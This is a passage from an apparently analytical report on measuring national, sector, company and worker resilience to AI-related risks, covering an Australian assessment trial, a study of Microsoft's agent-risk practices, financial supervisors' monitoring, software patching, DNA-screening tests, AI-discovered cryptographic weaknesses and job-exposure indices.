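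Gandhi and colleagues draw modest conclusions. Australia "may have opportunities" to improve its stockpiles and supply chains for health emergencies, its screening of chemical and biological orders, and its training for chemical and biological attacks. It may also have opportunities to improve the government's adherence to good cybersecurity practice and its cyber workforce. These last two overlap, because the paper supports its point about the workforce with the proportion of entities meeting core requirements, which measures practice. The only figure for the workforce itself is the number of people with code on GitHub, the code-sharing site where Cihon worked at the time, and most of them presumably write software rather than defend networks.

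They gave no overall score or label. The exercise was exploratory and meant to reveal practical difficulties, the main one being the lack of a baseline. They had not defined how resilient a country ought to be or collected matching data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, so the results were relative. Australia ranks second on dual-use research, meaning research that could also be used to cause harm, with a score of 50%, although it does not require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A high rank means only that most other countries are doing worse. A country can rank high and still be vulnerable, because an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

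One entry cites a language model, Anthropic's Claude, as its source. For Australia's health plan for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, the table records "CLAUDE grades B-" against a NATO standard. The entry does not give the model version or the marking criteria, so nobody can repeat or check the grading. The comparison is also odd because the NATO document is a doctrine for military medical support, while the Australian plan comes from a civilian health department. Language models could be useful for this work because much of the material is long policy documents, but an assessor would have to publish the instructions given to the model and compare a sample of its grades with those of human experts.

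The prototype also has no indicator that measures how far a country depends on a few foreign suppliers. Gandhi and colleagues' background section describes how a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media in July 2024, at a cost of more than A$1 billion. The framework's cyber category covers deliberate attacks, and the CrowdStrike failure was an accident, but an attacker who compromised such a supplier could cause the same disruption.

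### What the numbers measure

Several of the figures need correcting or qualifying, starting with hospital beds. The figure of 2.5 beds comes from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), and AIHW's *Hospital resources* shows that it counts public hospitals only. AIHW's *Hospitals and average available beds* includes private hospitals and gives 3.9 beds per 1,000 people in Australia in 2017–18, against an OECD average of 4.7. That places Australia about 17% below the average, compared with 46% below in the trial.

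The average also changes over time. Ontario Health Coalition's *OECD Hospital Beds Per 1000 Population in 2023*, which uses the OECD's statistics, gives an average of 4.2 beds per 1,000 people for 2023. A country that kept the same number of beds per head would have appeared to improve against the average as other countries cut theirs. AIHW adds that the number of beds does not necessarily indicate how easily people can get hospital care.

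The share of businesses reporting cyber incidents is harder to interpret, because it is not clear whether a high figure is bad. Lange and colleagues examined Eurostat's 2021 survey data, broken down by country and firm size, and found that where more firms took precautions, more firms also reported incidents. Each additional percentage point in the share of firms that control access to their networks went with a 0.43-point rise in the share reporting an incident. When Lange and colleagues accounted for how many firms had their own employees handling security, that figure fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant, while each additional point in the share of firms with in-house security staff went with a 0.34-point rise in reported incidents. Access controls are unlikely to cause incidents, and the most likely explanation is that firms with security staff are better at recognising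 them.

Australia's 30.5% could therefore reflect more attacks, greater use of digital technology, or better detection. The first would make the country more vulnerable, while the last would be a strength. European Union figures are similarly ambiguous. EUbusiness' *21 pct EU enterprises had ICT security incidents in 2023* puts the share at 42.2% in Finland and 12.1% in Bulgaria, but Finnish firms are unlikely to be more than three times as badly protected. Eurostat's question also covers outages caused by hardware or software failure, whereas SCAF's table lists the Australian figure under "cyberattack incidence". Lange and colleagues advise analysts to use survey data on incidents very carefully, and they consider data on the precautions firms take more reliable. On that advice, the share of Australian businesses that report preventive measures, 70%, would be a better indicator than the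 30.5%.

The 15% figure for government bodies measures precautions and is the most informative cyber figure in the trial, but it depends heavily on how the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cybersecurity agency, defines it. The figure comes from ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2024* (2024). ASD asks government bodies how far they have put eight protective measures in place, including patching, multi-factor authentication and regular backups, and gives each body the level of its weakest measure. In ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), only 22% of bodies reached Level 2 overall, on a scale from 0 to 3, although at least 46% reached it on each of seven of the eight measures. Averaging the eight would have made the same government look much better protected. ASD's method is suited to assessing protection against attackers who look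 for the weakest point, but the 15% figure does not mean that the other 85% had almost no protection.

The figure has also moved with its definition. It was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. ASD says it remains below its 2023 level mainly because the agency made Level 2 harder to reach in November 2023. Many Australian government bodies probably changed their defences little between 2023 and 2024, even though the figure fell. The fall still reflects a real increase in risk, because ASD raised the standard in response to new methods of attack. Under the older rules, security questions could count as a second proof of identity, and a body that still relied on them in 2024 was less safe than before even if its defences had not changed.

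Level 2 is required only for non-corporate bodies, which made up 101 of the 180 bodies that answered the 2025 survey.

The choice of indicator can matter more than any of these details. In 2024, 15% of government bodies reached Level 2, while 86% had a plan for responding to a cyber incident. A table with a single measure of the government's readiness could use either figure. ITU's top rating for Australia is consistent with the higher one. The ITU's index relies mainly on a questionnaire to governments about their commitments, such as laws, national bodies and training. Lange and colleagues call these inputs, and distinguish them from outputs (what firms and agencies do differently as a result) and outcomes (how much harm follows). Inputs are the easiest to observe but the furthest from the harm. Lange and colleagues also find that the ITU's scores vary little across OECD countries, so the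 index would be of little help in comparing rich countries.

### How weights decide a ranking

Suppose an assessor had good data for two countries and wanted to know which is better placed. The invented scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better, so a high score for vulnerability means the country is not very vulnerable.

| | Country P | Country Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.9 | 0.5 | P |
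| Coping capacity | 0.4 | 0.7 | Q |
| Adaptive capacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | Equal |
| Average, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.57 | P |
| Average, double weight on coping capacity | 0.55 | 0.60 | Q |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.40 | 0.50 | Q |

P comes first with equal weights, but Q comes first if the assessor counts coping capacity twice. Let w be the weight on coping capacity, with the other two categories sharing the remainder equally. P's lead over Q is then 0.2 − 0.5w, so P is ahead when w is below 0.4 and Q is ahead when w is above it. Equal weighting means w is about 0.33, so a modest change of opinion about the importance of coping capacity can reverse the order. The last row applies ASD's rule of judging by the weakest element, which also puts Q first.

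The data don't determine which weights are right. Someone worried about a sudden attack on hospitals might put most weight on coping capacity, while someone planning for the next twenty years might put it on adaptive capacity. Past disasters could help if there were enough of them to show which conditions mattered most. Gandhi and colleagues point out that weights are hard to set where data on past shocks are sparse. Data on national-scale AI-assisted attacks are sparse in this way. The usual solution is to weight all categories equally. Lange and colleagues call this a "(false) agnostic choice", because treating two categories as equally important is also a judgement.

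Published indices require such choices. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) scores how countries govern AI, not how vulnerable they are. It gives equal weight to five dimensions, then applies a penalty to the final score based on a separate indicator for AI systems with unacceptable risks. Its methodology paper, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), reports that an independent statistical check found the framework robust, but adds that other assumptions could change some scores and rankings. An assessor who ranks countries by their vulnerability to AI could at least do the same, by recomputing the order under a range of weights and reporting which positions change, which would show that P and Q are too close to rank.

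The alternative is to publish the indicators side by side without a total, which Lange and colleagues call a dashboard. The Australian trial is in effect a dashboard. A health ministry can use it to look at stockpiles and ignore software developers, and it has no hidden weights, though someone still had to choose what to include. But few people will read a dashboard. A single number is easy to compare and to report in a newspaper, and a poor ranking can push a government to act. Gandhi and colleagues had good reason to avoid a total, because Australia's data were so uneven. It would have combined a count of public hospital beds, a survey of six hospitals and a grade from a language model into a figure that looked as reliable as any other.

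### A version for companies

By early December 2026, there seemed to be no second country assessment and no independent critique of SCAF. The one substantial follow-up, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Catherine Simons, Alexander Saeri, Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson, August 2026), changes what the framework measures. It examines what a company adds to society's vulnerability or resilience when it deploys AI agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks with some independence. SCAF takes the state of society as given, so that a company can take account of it, while the new version treats the company as one of the causes of that state. If hospitals come to depend on one firm's agents, a fault in those agents becomes a weakness of the health system, regardless of how much the firm itself stands to lose.

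Simons and colleagues took most of their indicators from recommended practices for managing the risks of AI agents, which the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2026. They sorted the high-priority practices by whether each mainly affects background vulnerability, recovery from harm or prevention of harm. Few practices covered background vulnerability or the transformative part of prevention, so they added indicators for the reach of a company's agents and for the defensive tools it provides. They then applied the resulting 16 indicators to Microsoft.

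| Category | Indicator | What the Microsoft documents contained |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Deployment reach | Ambitions for very wide use; little detail on safety-critical settings |
| | Autonomy scope | A planned progression from assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers" |
| | Anthropomorphic framing (presenting agents as if they were staff) | "Digital colleagues" whom employees can "hire" |
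| | Use boundaries | Limits exist, but many high-stakes uses trigger internal notification, not a ban |
| Coping capacity | Rapid intervention | Automated checks that stop risky actions; no commitment to an emergency shutdown |
| | Behavioural logging | Strong evidence of audit trails |
| | Tiered oversight (sending risky decisions to a person) | Present, but unclear about which decisions always need a person |
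| | Error remediation | Mostly repair of security problems, not redress for people harmed |
| Adaptive capacity | Identity binding (a traceable identity and limited permissions for each agent) | Very well covered |
| | Incident disclosure | Thin and inconsistent |
| | Discovery bounty (rewards for outsiders who find faults) | General programmes; none specific to agents |
| | Risk thresholds | Defined, without a ban on deploying models in the highest tier |
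| | Capability evaluation | Very well covered |
| | External red teaming (outside experts attacking the system to find weaknesses) | Some outside testing, but much emphasis on an internal team |
| Adaptive capacity, transformative part | Defensive provision | The dominant theme of recent publications |
| | Customer governance (tools for customers to control their agents) | Well covered |

To choose a company, they searched the AI governance documents of 201 firms for terms related to agents and read the documents of the six firms with the most matches. They chose Microsoft, whose documents were unusually rich, which made gaps harder to find. They collected 21 documents that represented Microsoft's own position, searched them for 306 keywords and read the passages around each match. They kept the 142 excerpts that fitted an indicator and judged, for example, whether each was a commitment or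 an aspiration and whether it left responsibility with Microsoft or passed it to customers.

Simons and colleagues mainly found that coverage was strongest where resilience also helps to sell products. Customers will pay for security software and for tools that keep track of their agents. Coverage was weaker where a commitment would burden the company, as with firm limits on deployment, emergency shutdown, compensation and incident disclosure. For example, Microsoft's thresholds include a critical tier for models that can fully automate AI research and development, but the consequence of reaching it is "further review and mitigations". Simons and colleagues expect companies with similar incentives to have similar profiles, but results from one company cannot confirm that.

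They also found that Microsoft's profile was strongest on adaptive capacity, which they considered unsurprising because managing risk within a company largely consists of building that capacity. A simpler reason is that eight of the 16 indicators measure adaptive capacity, while each of the other two dimensions has only four. Simons and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and attribute it to the practices that experts recommend. The imbalance would carry over into any score, because a plain average of the 16 indicators would give adaptive capacity half the weight.

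Counting mentions would be a poor basis for a score too. Risk thresholds had the most matches of any indicator, 25, and error remediation was fourth with 15, yet the analysis found both inadequate. A company can write a great deal about remediation without promising to compensate anyone. How the excerpts are interpreted therefore matters more than the search, and readers can disagree about them. For example, Simons and colleagues write in their discussion of the findings that the documents did not address rapid intervention, but their table of evidence includes a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky actions by agents while they are running. They may have been looking for an emergency shutdown, although their own definition covers anything that halts, suspends or contains an agent's actions. They leave it to future work to test whether independent coders would reach the same results.

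All the evidence comes from what Microsoft has chosen to publish. Simons and colleagues could not verify that the company carries out the measures it describes, and they ask readers to treat a missing measure as "absent-from-evidence, rather than absent-in-fact". Still, they think a measure nobody mentions is less likely to exist than one the company advertises. This assumption is reasonable for rewards to outsiders who find faults, which only work if people know about them. It is less convincing for emergency procedures, which a company may keep confidential for security reasons. ASD, for instance, does not name the government bodies in its survey because information about their defences could make them targets.

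## Assessing sectors and institutions by survey, monitoring and direct test

The Microsoft study shows that an outsider can learn little from what a company publishes about itself. To find out how well a bank, a hospital network or a whole industry would withstand an AI-assisted attack, an assessor can also ask experts, collect data through the institutions' supervisors, or test the defence itself. Expert judgement has the widest coverage and costs the least, but it is the weakest evidence. A direct test gives the strongest evidence, though usually about only one defence and one kind of attack.

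### What experts think

The broadest collection of expert judgement is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions in repeated rounds and see the group's anonymous answers between rounds, so that they can revise their own. In this one, 272 experts from 37 countries took part from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Of those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at companies developing the most advanced AI.

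The experts rated vulnerability on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant extremely vulnerable. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

| Group | Median ratings |
|---|---|
| AI users, and people affected by AI without necessarily using it | 4 to 5 for nearly all risks |
| AI developers | Typically 3 to 4 |
| Providers of computing power, cloud services and data | 2 for most risks |
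| Information sector (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications, data processing) | 4 to 5 for disinformation and loss of privacy |
| National security | 4 to 5 for dangerous AI capabilities, and for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Finance and insurance | Similarly high for fraud, attacks on AI systems and failures of AI systems |
| Health care | 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI |
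| Hospitality, arts, and agriculture and manufacturing | 2 to 3 |

Averaged over all the risks, information, finance and national security came out as the most vulnerable sectors.

The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of the answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. This standard was met by 81% of actor ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The researchers conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. The scale may account for some of the difference, because it stops at 5. Experts who think a group is extremely vulnerable and experts who think it is far worse off than that must both answer 5, while experts who lean either way from the middle can choose 2 or 4. Seeing the group's earlier answers may also have drawn some experts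 towards the majority.

Even complete agreement would show only what AI specialists believe. Most of them presumably have no inside knowledge of how a hospital restores its records or how a bank checks its payments. The study's definition of vulnerability combines how far an actor depends on AI systems with how much harm it would suffer, but does not separately include how well it could cope. Some of the sectors are also very broad. One of the 14 combines shops, warehouses, transport and utilities, so an energy ministry cannot use the ratings to find out how vulnerable the electricity grid is.

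The ratings are more useful for deciding which sectors to examine. A government that can examine three sectors closely could reasonably start with the three highest-rated. The researchers describe disagreement about vulnerability as largely empirical, meaning that better evidence could in principle settle it.

The World Economic Forum surveys people inside organisations about perceived cyber readiness, and Bengio and colleagues reproduce results from the survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In the Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*, 15% of respondents in Europe and North America lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36% in Africa and 42% in Latin America.

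Respondents like these know their own organisations better than an outside panel does, and the regional gap is large enough to deserve attention. But the survey measures confidence, and a security chief who has just seen an exercise go badly may be less confident than one who has never run one, even though the first organisation is now better prepared. The incident figures in the Australian trial have the same problem, because firms that look harder find more incidents. The Forum could check its survey by comparing respondents' confidence with how their organisations later performed in an attack or an exercise.

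### What supervisors can count

Banks have to answer questions from their supervisors, which makes finance a good place to see what monitoring can achieve. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, surveyed its member authorities in early 2025 for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). It received 28 responses, one from an international organisation and the rest from authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most respondents collected data on how financial firms use AI, but far fewer had a way to tell whether that use made the financial system fragile.

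The FSB proposes indicators for several kinds of vulnerability. The table gives a selection, with the main obstacle to using each.

| Question | Proposed indicator | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How much do firms rely on outside suppliers? | Share of AI applications that third parties provide | Some firms count a bought model that they have modified as their own, and others do not |
| Would a failure stop an essential service? | Registers of critical AI services | Authorities mostly rely on each firm's own judgement of what is critical |
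| Do many firms rely on the same supplier? | Number of critical services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group | Firms know little about their suppliers' suppliers |
| Could they switch? | Cost of switching and the time it takes | Few authorities seem to study this in depth |
| Would automated traders all sell at once? | Number of firms using each popular model or source of training data | This is only a proxy, and nobody has a direct measure |
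| How often does AI play a part in cyber incidents? | Attacks on firms, internal incidents and incidents at suppliers | General incident reports often do not make AI's part clear |

Another gap is that fewer than half of the authorities collected monitoring data every year, and none collected it more often. Most of the surveys were voluntary, so the firms that answered may differ from those that did not. Authorities also found it hard to monitor AI suppliers outside financial regulation, and they generally do not survey them.

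Even simple counts can reveal a lot. The FSB draws on a 2024 survey of financial firms in Britain by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Third parties had implemented 33% of the AI uses that firms reported, up from 17% in 2022. The three most frequently named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all supplier mentions, up from 18%. The top three cloud companies accounted for about three quarters of cloud use.

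Dependence on a few suppliers was therefore growing quickly, but the survey does not show how much harm a failure would do. Firms rated only about 16% of third-party uses as highly material. Since third-party uses were 33% of the total, roughly one AI use in 20 was both important and supplied from outside. A bank that uses one supplier for ten minor tasks, such as summarising meetings, adds more to the count of third-party uses than a bank that uses it once, to decide which payments to block as fraudulent, but the second bank would suffer more if the supplier failed. The two authorities have since carried out a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

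Counting suppliers can also miss a shared weakness further up the chain. Suppose three banks each buy fraud detection from a different company, but all three companies rent computers from the same cloud provider. A register of direct suppliers would show no concentration, yet one failure at the cloud provider would leave all three banks without fraud detection. The FSB wants supervisors to look at these indirect dependencies and calls them among the hardest to assess.

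Studying outages avoids some of these difficulties, because outages reveal dependence without anyone having to report it. The FSB cites a study by Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao that found robust associations between ChatGPT outages and trading volume, the variability of returns, and the gap between buying and selling prices. The study concerns investors' use of a chatbot, not the critical operations of banks, but supervisors could apply the method more widely. After any outage at a large AI supplier, they could ask which services slowed down and how long firms took to find a substitute.

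### From monitoring to stress tests

Supervisors can go beyond monitoring with a stress test, in which they describe a severe event and firms work out how they would cope with it. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of British MPs, called for such tests in a report on AI in finance. According to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*, the committee accused regulators of a "wait and see" approach and wanted the tests to prepare firms for market shocks triggered by automated systems. During the inquiry, an outage at Amazon's cloud business knocked Lloyds Banking Group offline, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told the MPs that an AI-specific market stress test would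 be valuable.

In a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism and denied that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations focused on "herding", in which AI agents sell the same assets at the same time and deepen a fall in prices. This work addresses a gap the FSB had pointed out six months earlier, when it wrote that neither stress-test results nor measures of how AI models interact in markets were available. The FSB had also found little empirical evidence that AI was causing markets to move together, so for now the simulations explore a hypothetical risk.

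By November the Bank had shifted its attention towards cyberattacks and failures of shared technology. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee wrote that more capable AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability. It added that common technologies and providers were deepening the connections between firms. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience. It is also preparing an exercise on how the financial authorities would coordinate if several cyber incidents happened at once.

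The 2027 test will therefore examine how firms respond to sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption of services. The MPs had asked mainly about automated systems causing market turmoil. A bank could do well in one kind of test and badly in the other, because even a bank with excellent backups can lose heavily when every trading system sells at once.

British rules require banks to set a limit on tolerable disruption to each important service, and supervisors can test operational resilience against that limit. If a bank has decided that customers must never be without payments for more than two days, the supervisor can describe an attack that disables a shared supplier and ask whether the bank would restore payments in time. The supervisor would then learn whether the bank could manage without the supplier, whereas monitoring would reveal only that the bank uses it.

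The result is still partly a prediction, because the bank describes how it would respond and its staff may overestimate their abilities. It also depends on the scenario, because if the supervisor imagines an attacker less capable than one using the next AI model could be, every bank may pass and the sector may still be in danger.

### Measuring repairs to software

Records of what cyber defenders have done are stronger evidence than descriptions of what they would do. One important measure is repair capacity, the rate at which organisations can fix known flaws in their software.

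AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected defenders early access to its strongest models to search important software for flaws, and it keeps a public ledger of what the models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026).

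That percentage probably understates the repairs. Some of the reports may have been only days old, and maintainers may have fixed flaws that the ledger still listed as open. Some maintainers may also have put off fixing minor flaws. The median time from report to repair, calculated separately for serious and minor flaws, would be a better measure. Still, slow record-keeping seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

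Finding flaws faster does not necessarily make anyone safer. Suppose a small team maintains software that hospitals use. It receives 30 reports of flaws a month and can fix 20, so its backlog grows by 120 a year. An AI model then triples the number of reports to 90 a month, and AI coding tools help the team fix 30. The backlog now grows by 720 a year. Whether the hospitals are worse off depends on who else can find the flaws. If only the defenders have the model, attackers may never learn of most of them, but once attackers have a similar model, they could find any unrepaired flaw too.

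Attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded security flaws, and that share has held steady as the number of flaws has grown. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

Defenders have more than twice as many exploited flaws to deal with, even though the share of flaws that attackers exploit has barely changed. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws mean about 1,400 exploited ones, while the total for 2025 would have meant fewer than 700. The percentage also covers only exploitation that somebody has noticed, and attackers may yet use some of the flaws recorded this autumn.

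The 1.4% is still useful to an institution with limited staff, because it means that fixing the right flaws first matters more than fixing all of them. If the 4,866 open flaws in Anthropic's ledger were typical, attackers would exploit about 68 of them, but these flaws may well not be typical, since Glasswing concentrates on important software. Maintainers can't be certain which flaws attackers will exploit, but they can give priority to those that an attacker could reach over the internet or that affect many hospitals.

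A hospital remains exposed to a software flaw for the time the maintainer takes to write a patch plus the time the hospital takes to install it. An assessor can measure the hospital's part directly by recording how many days each of the last 20 urgent patches took to reach every machine. If the median is four days but one department's scanners took five months, the assessor has found a weakness that a questionnaire about the hospital's patching policy would probably have missed.

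### Testing the screening of DNA orders

Researchers can test some defences more directly by giving them examples of what they should stop and counting how many get through. Companies that make synthetic DNA, for example, use screening software to compare customers' orders with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. Once AI tools could design proteins, it was unclear whether the software would still recognise a dangerous protein that one of these tools had redesigned.

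Bruce Wittmann, Tessa Alexanian and colleagues tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). The team included researchers at Microsoft and people who develop or use screening software. They generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools. They did all of this on computers and made none of the proteins.

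The existing tools did not reliably detect the redesigned versions. The researchers shared the problem with the developers, who produced updates. When the researchers repeated the test, the updated tools caught on average about 97% of the versions the researchers considered most likely to work like the original protein.

Wittmann and colleagues measured the software's performance against a particular capability. They ran the same test before and after the repair, so they could show that it helped. This is much better evidence than a country's biosecurity score, which would be the same whether the software caught every redesigned protein or none.

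The result applies only to that part of the defence. Nobody made the proteins, so the 97% depends on computer predictions of which ones would work. It does not mean that 97% of dangerous orders would fail in practice. Better software also makes no difference at a company that does no screening. But a person who obtained the DNA would still face many other obstacles, including laboratory work like that in the trial with novices. The test will need repeating, because the next generation of design tools may produce versions that the updated software misses.

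Such tests produce information that could help an attacker. Wittmann and colleagues arranged for the screening companies to receive the updates before publication and restricted access to the most sensitive data and methods. Governments and companies that rely on the screening can learn that it had a weakness and how far the updates reduced it, without learning how to exploit what remains.

### When the details of an attack are secret

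Institutions had much less information to work with on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers, rest on different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses.

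Almost nobody outside the two companies and a few governments can make full use of what this capability evaluation found. A hospital's encryption did not change on 5 December, but its managers now have reason to trust it less, and they cannot tell which parts are in doubt. They cannot test it the way the DNA researchers tested the screening software, because they do not have the attack. Institutions around the world use the same few encryption algorithms, which makes encryption an even more widely shared dependency than the cloud providers that worry financial supervisors.

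Official warnings differed in tone. On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued its own notice describing "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery as new and valid but also saw no immediate threat.

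Both American descriptions could be right, because institutions need to keep their secrets for different lengths of time. The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for the threat from quantum computers that also fits this case. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years an institution needs to replace its encryption, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. The institution has a problem if

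x + y > z

An attacker can copy encrypted messages today and store them until they can be read. The institution keeps using the old encryption for y years, and the last message it sends that way must stay secret for another x years. An intelligence agency that must keep secrets for 30 years may already be at risk when a shop protecting this week's card payments is not.

An institution that is not among the few informed cannot estimate z, but it can find out x and y for each of its systems. It first has to list where it uses encryption, what each use protects and who can change it. The table shows part of such a list for an imaginary hospital.

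| System | Years the data must stay secret (x) | Years to replace the encryption (y) | x + y | Who can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records sent to other hospitals | 50 | 3 | 53 | The hospital, together with the other hospitals |
| Online booking of appointments | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | The company that runs the website |
| Checks that updates for drug pumps are genuine | 0 | 8 | 8 | The maker of the pumps |

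The records have by far the highest total, and the hospital can do nothing about copies that an attacker has already made. But replacing the encryption in one year instead of three would protect two years' worth of new messages. The danger with the pumps is that an attacker could forge an update, so secrecy does not matter and only the replacement time counts. That time is long because the hospital may have to buy new pumps. No national index would reveal this, and the hospital might not know until it asked the manufacturer.

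National agencies recommended such lists well before December, because of quantum computers. In 2023, American agencies advised organisations to list their vulnerable cryptography and ask suppliers about their plans. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set targets to find all the systems that need to change by 2028, move the most important ones by 2031 and finish by 2035. The discoveries make that timetable look slow. The NSA has now urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier.

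The companies' change of plan shows that an institution's replacement time can change. It depends on money, staff and priority, so it is a good measure of adaptive capacity. Two companies with thousands of engineers can probably shorten it far more than a hospital that depends on the makers of its pumps and scanners. A hospital with no list of its systems has a longer replacement time than it thinks, because it must first find the ones it has overlooked, including encryption inside software it bought.

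The numbers in such a list are estimates by the institution and its suppliers, and both may be too optimistic. The hospital can check them without knowing anything about the secret attack. It can move one system, such as the online booking service, to the new standards and record how long the work takes. If the supplier expected the job to take six months and it takes 15, the hospital has good reason to doubt the supplier's other estimates.

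## Assessing workers: task exposure and the ability to adapt

A hospital can time a move to new encryption by trying it on one system, but researchers can't lay people off to test how well they cope. Labour economists instead estimate this from national statistics. The United States publishes detailed figures on what people do at work, what they own and where the jobs are. Researchers can use these to rate nearly every occupation on how much of its work AI could do and how well its workers would cope with losing their jobs.

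### From tasks to an exposure score

A task-exposure score estimates how much of a job AI could do or speed up. Most researchers start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists nearly 19,000 tasks for about 900 occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and two colleagues, 2023) used it to produce scores that became standard, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a tool built on a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone would meet this test, 0.5 if meeting it would require more software built around the chatbot, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its task scores.

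Here is an invented example for a receptionist at a doctor's surgery, with tasks weighted by time.

| Task | Share of time | Could AI halve the time? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering written enquiries | 35% | Yes, a chatbot alone could | 1 |
| Booking and moving appointments | 40% | Only with software linked to the surgery's calendar | 0.5 |
| Helping patients at the desk | 25% | No | 0 |

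The receptionist's exposure is 0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.55.

This calculation is a capability evaluation applied to a list of tasks, so its result changes when AI does. It uses no information about the receptionist. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) had three language models rate the same tasks against four stages of AI. Average exposure rose from about 12 on a 100-point scale, for the machine learning that preceded chatbots, to 45 for AI agents. If developers withdrew their models, exposure would drop, but the receptionist's savings and chances of finding other work would not change.

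Task exposure is therefore closer to a measure of the hazard than to "exposure" as disaster researchers use the word.

### Adding the ability to adapt

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates what measures of task exposure leave out, which is how well the people in each occupation could get through losing their job. Its index covers 356 occupations with 95.9% of the US workforce. Manning and Aguirre chose the index's four components because earlier studies linked each one to how much job loss harms workers.

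| Component | Measure for each occupation | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | People with savings suffer less financial distress and can search for longer |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Displaced Americans aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35–44 |
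| Local job density | Average density of all jobs in the areas where its members work | In Sweden, displaced workers in sparsely populated areas lost more earnings |
| Transferable skills | Similarity of its skills and activities to those of other occupations | A 10-point rise in transferability went with earnings losses 1–4% smaller |

The skills component needs a formula. For occupation *i*, transferability is

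T_i = Σ_j E_j s_ij (1 + g_j) / Σ_j E_j (1 + g_j)

where E_j is the number of people who work in occupation *j*, s_ij is how similar the two occupations' skills are, and g_j is the official forecast of growth in *j* from 2024 to 2034. An occupation scores well if its skills resemble those of large and growing occupations.

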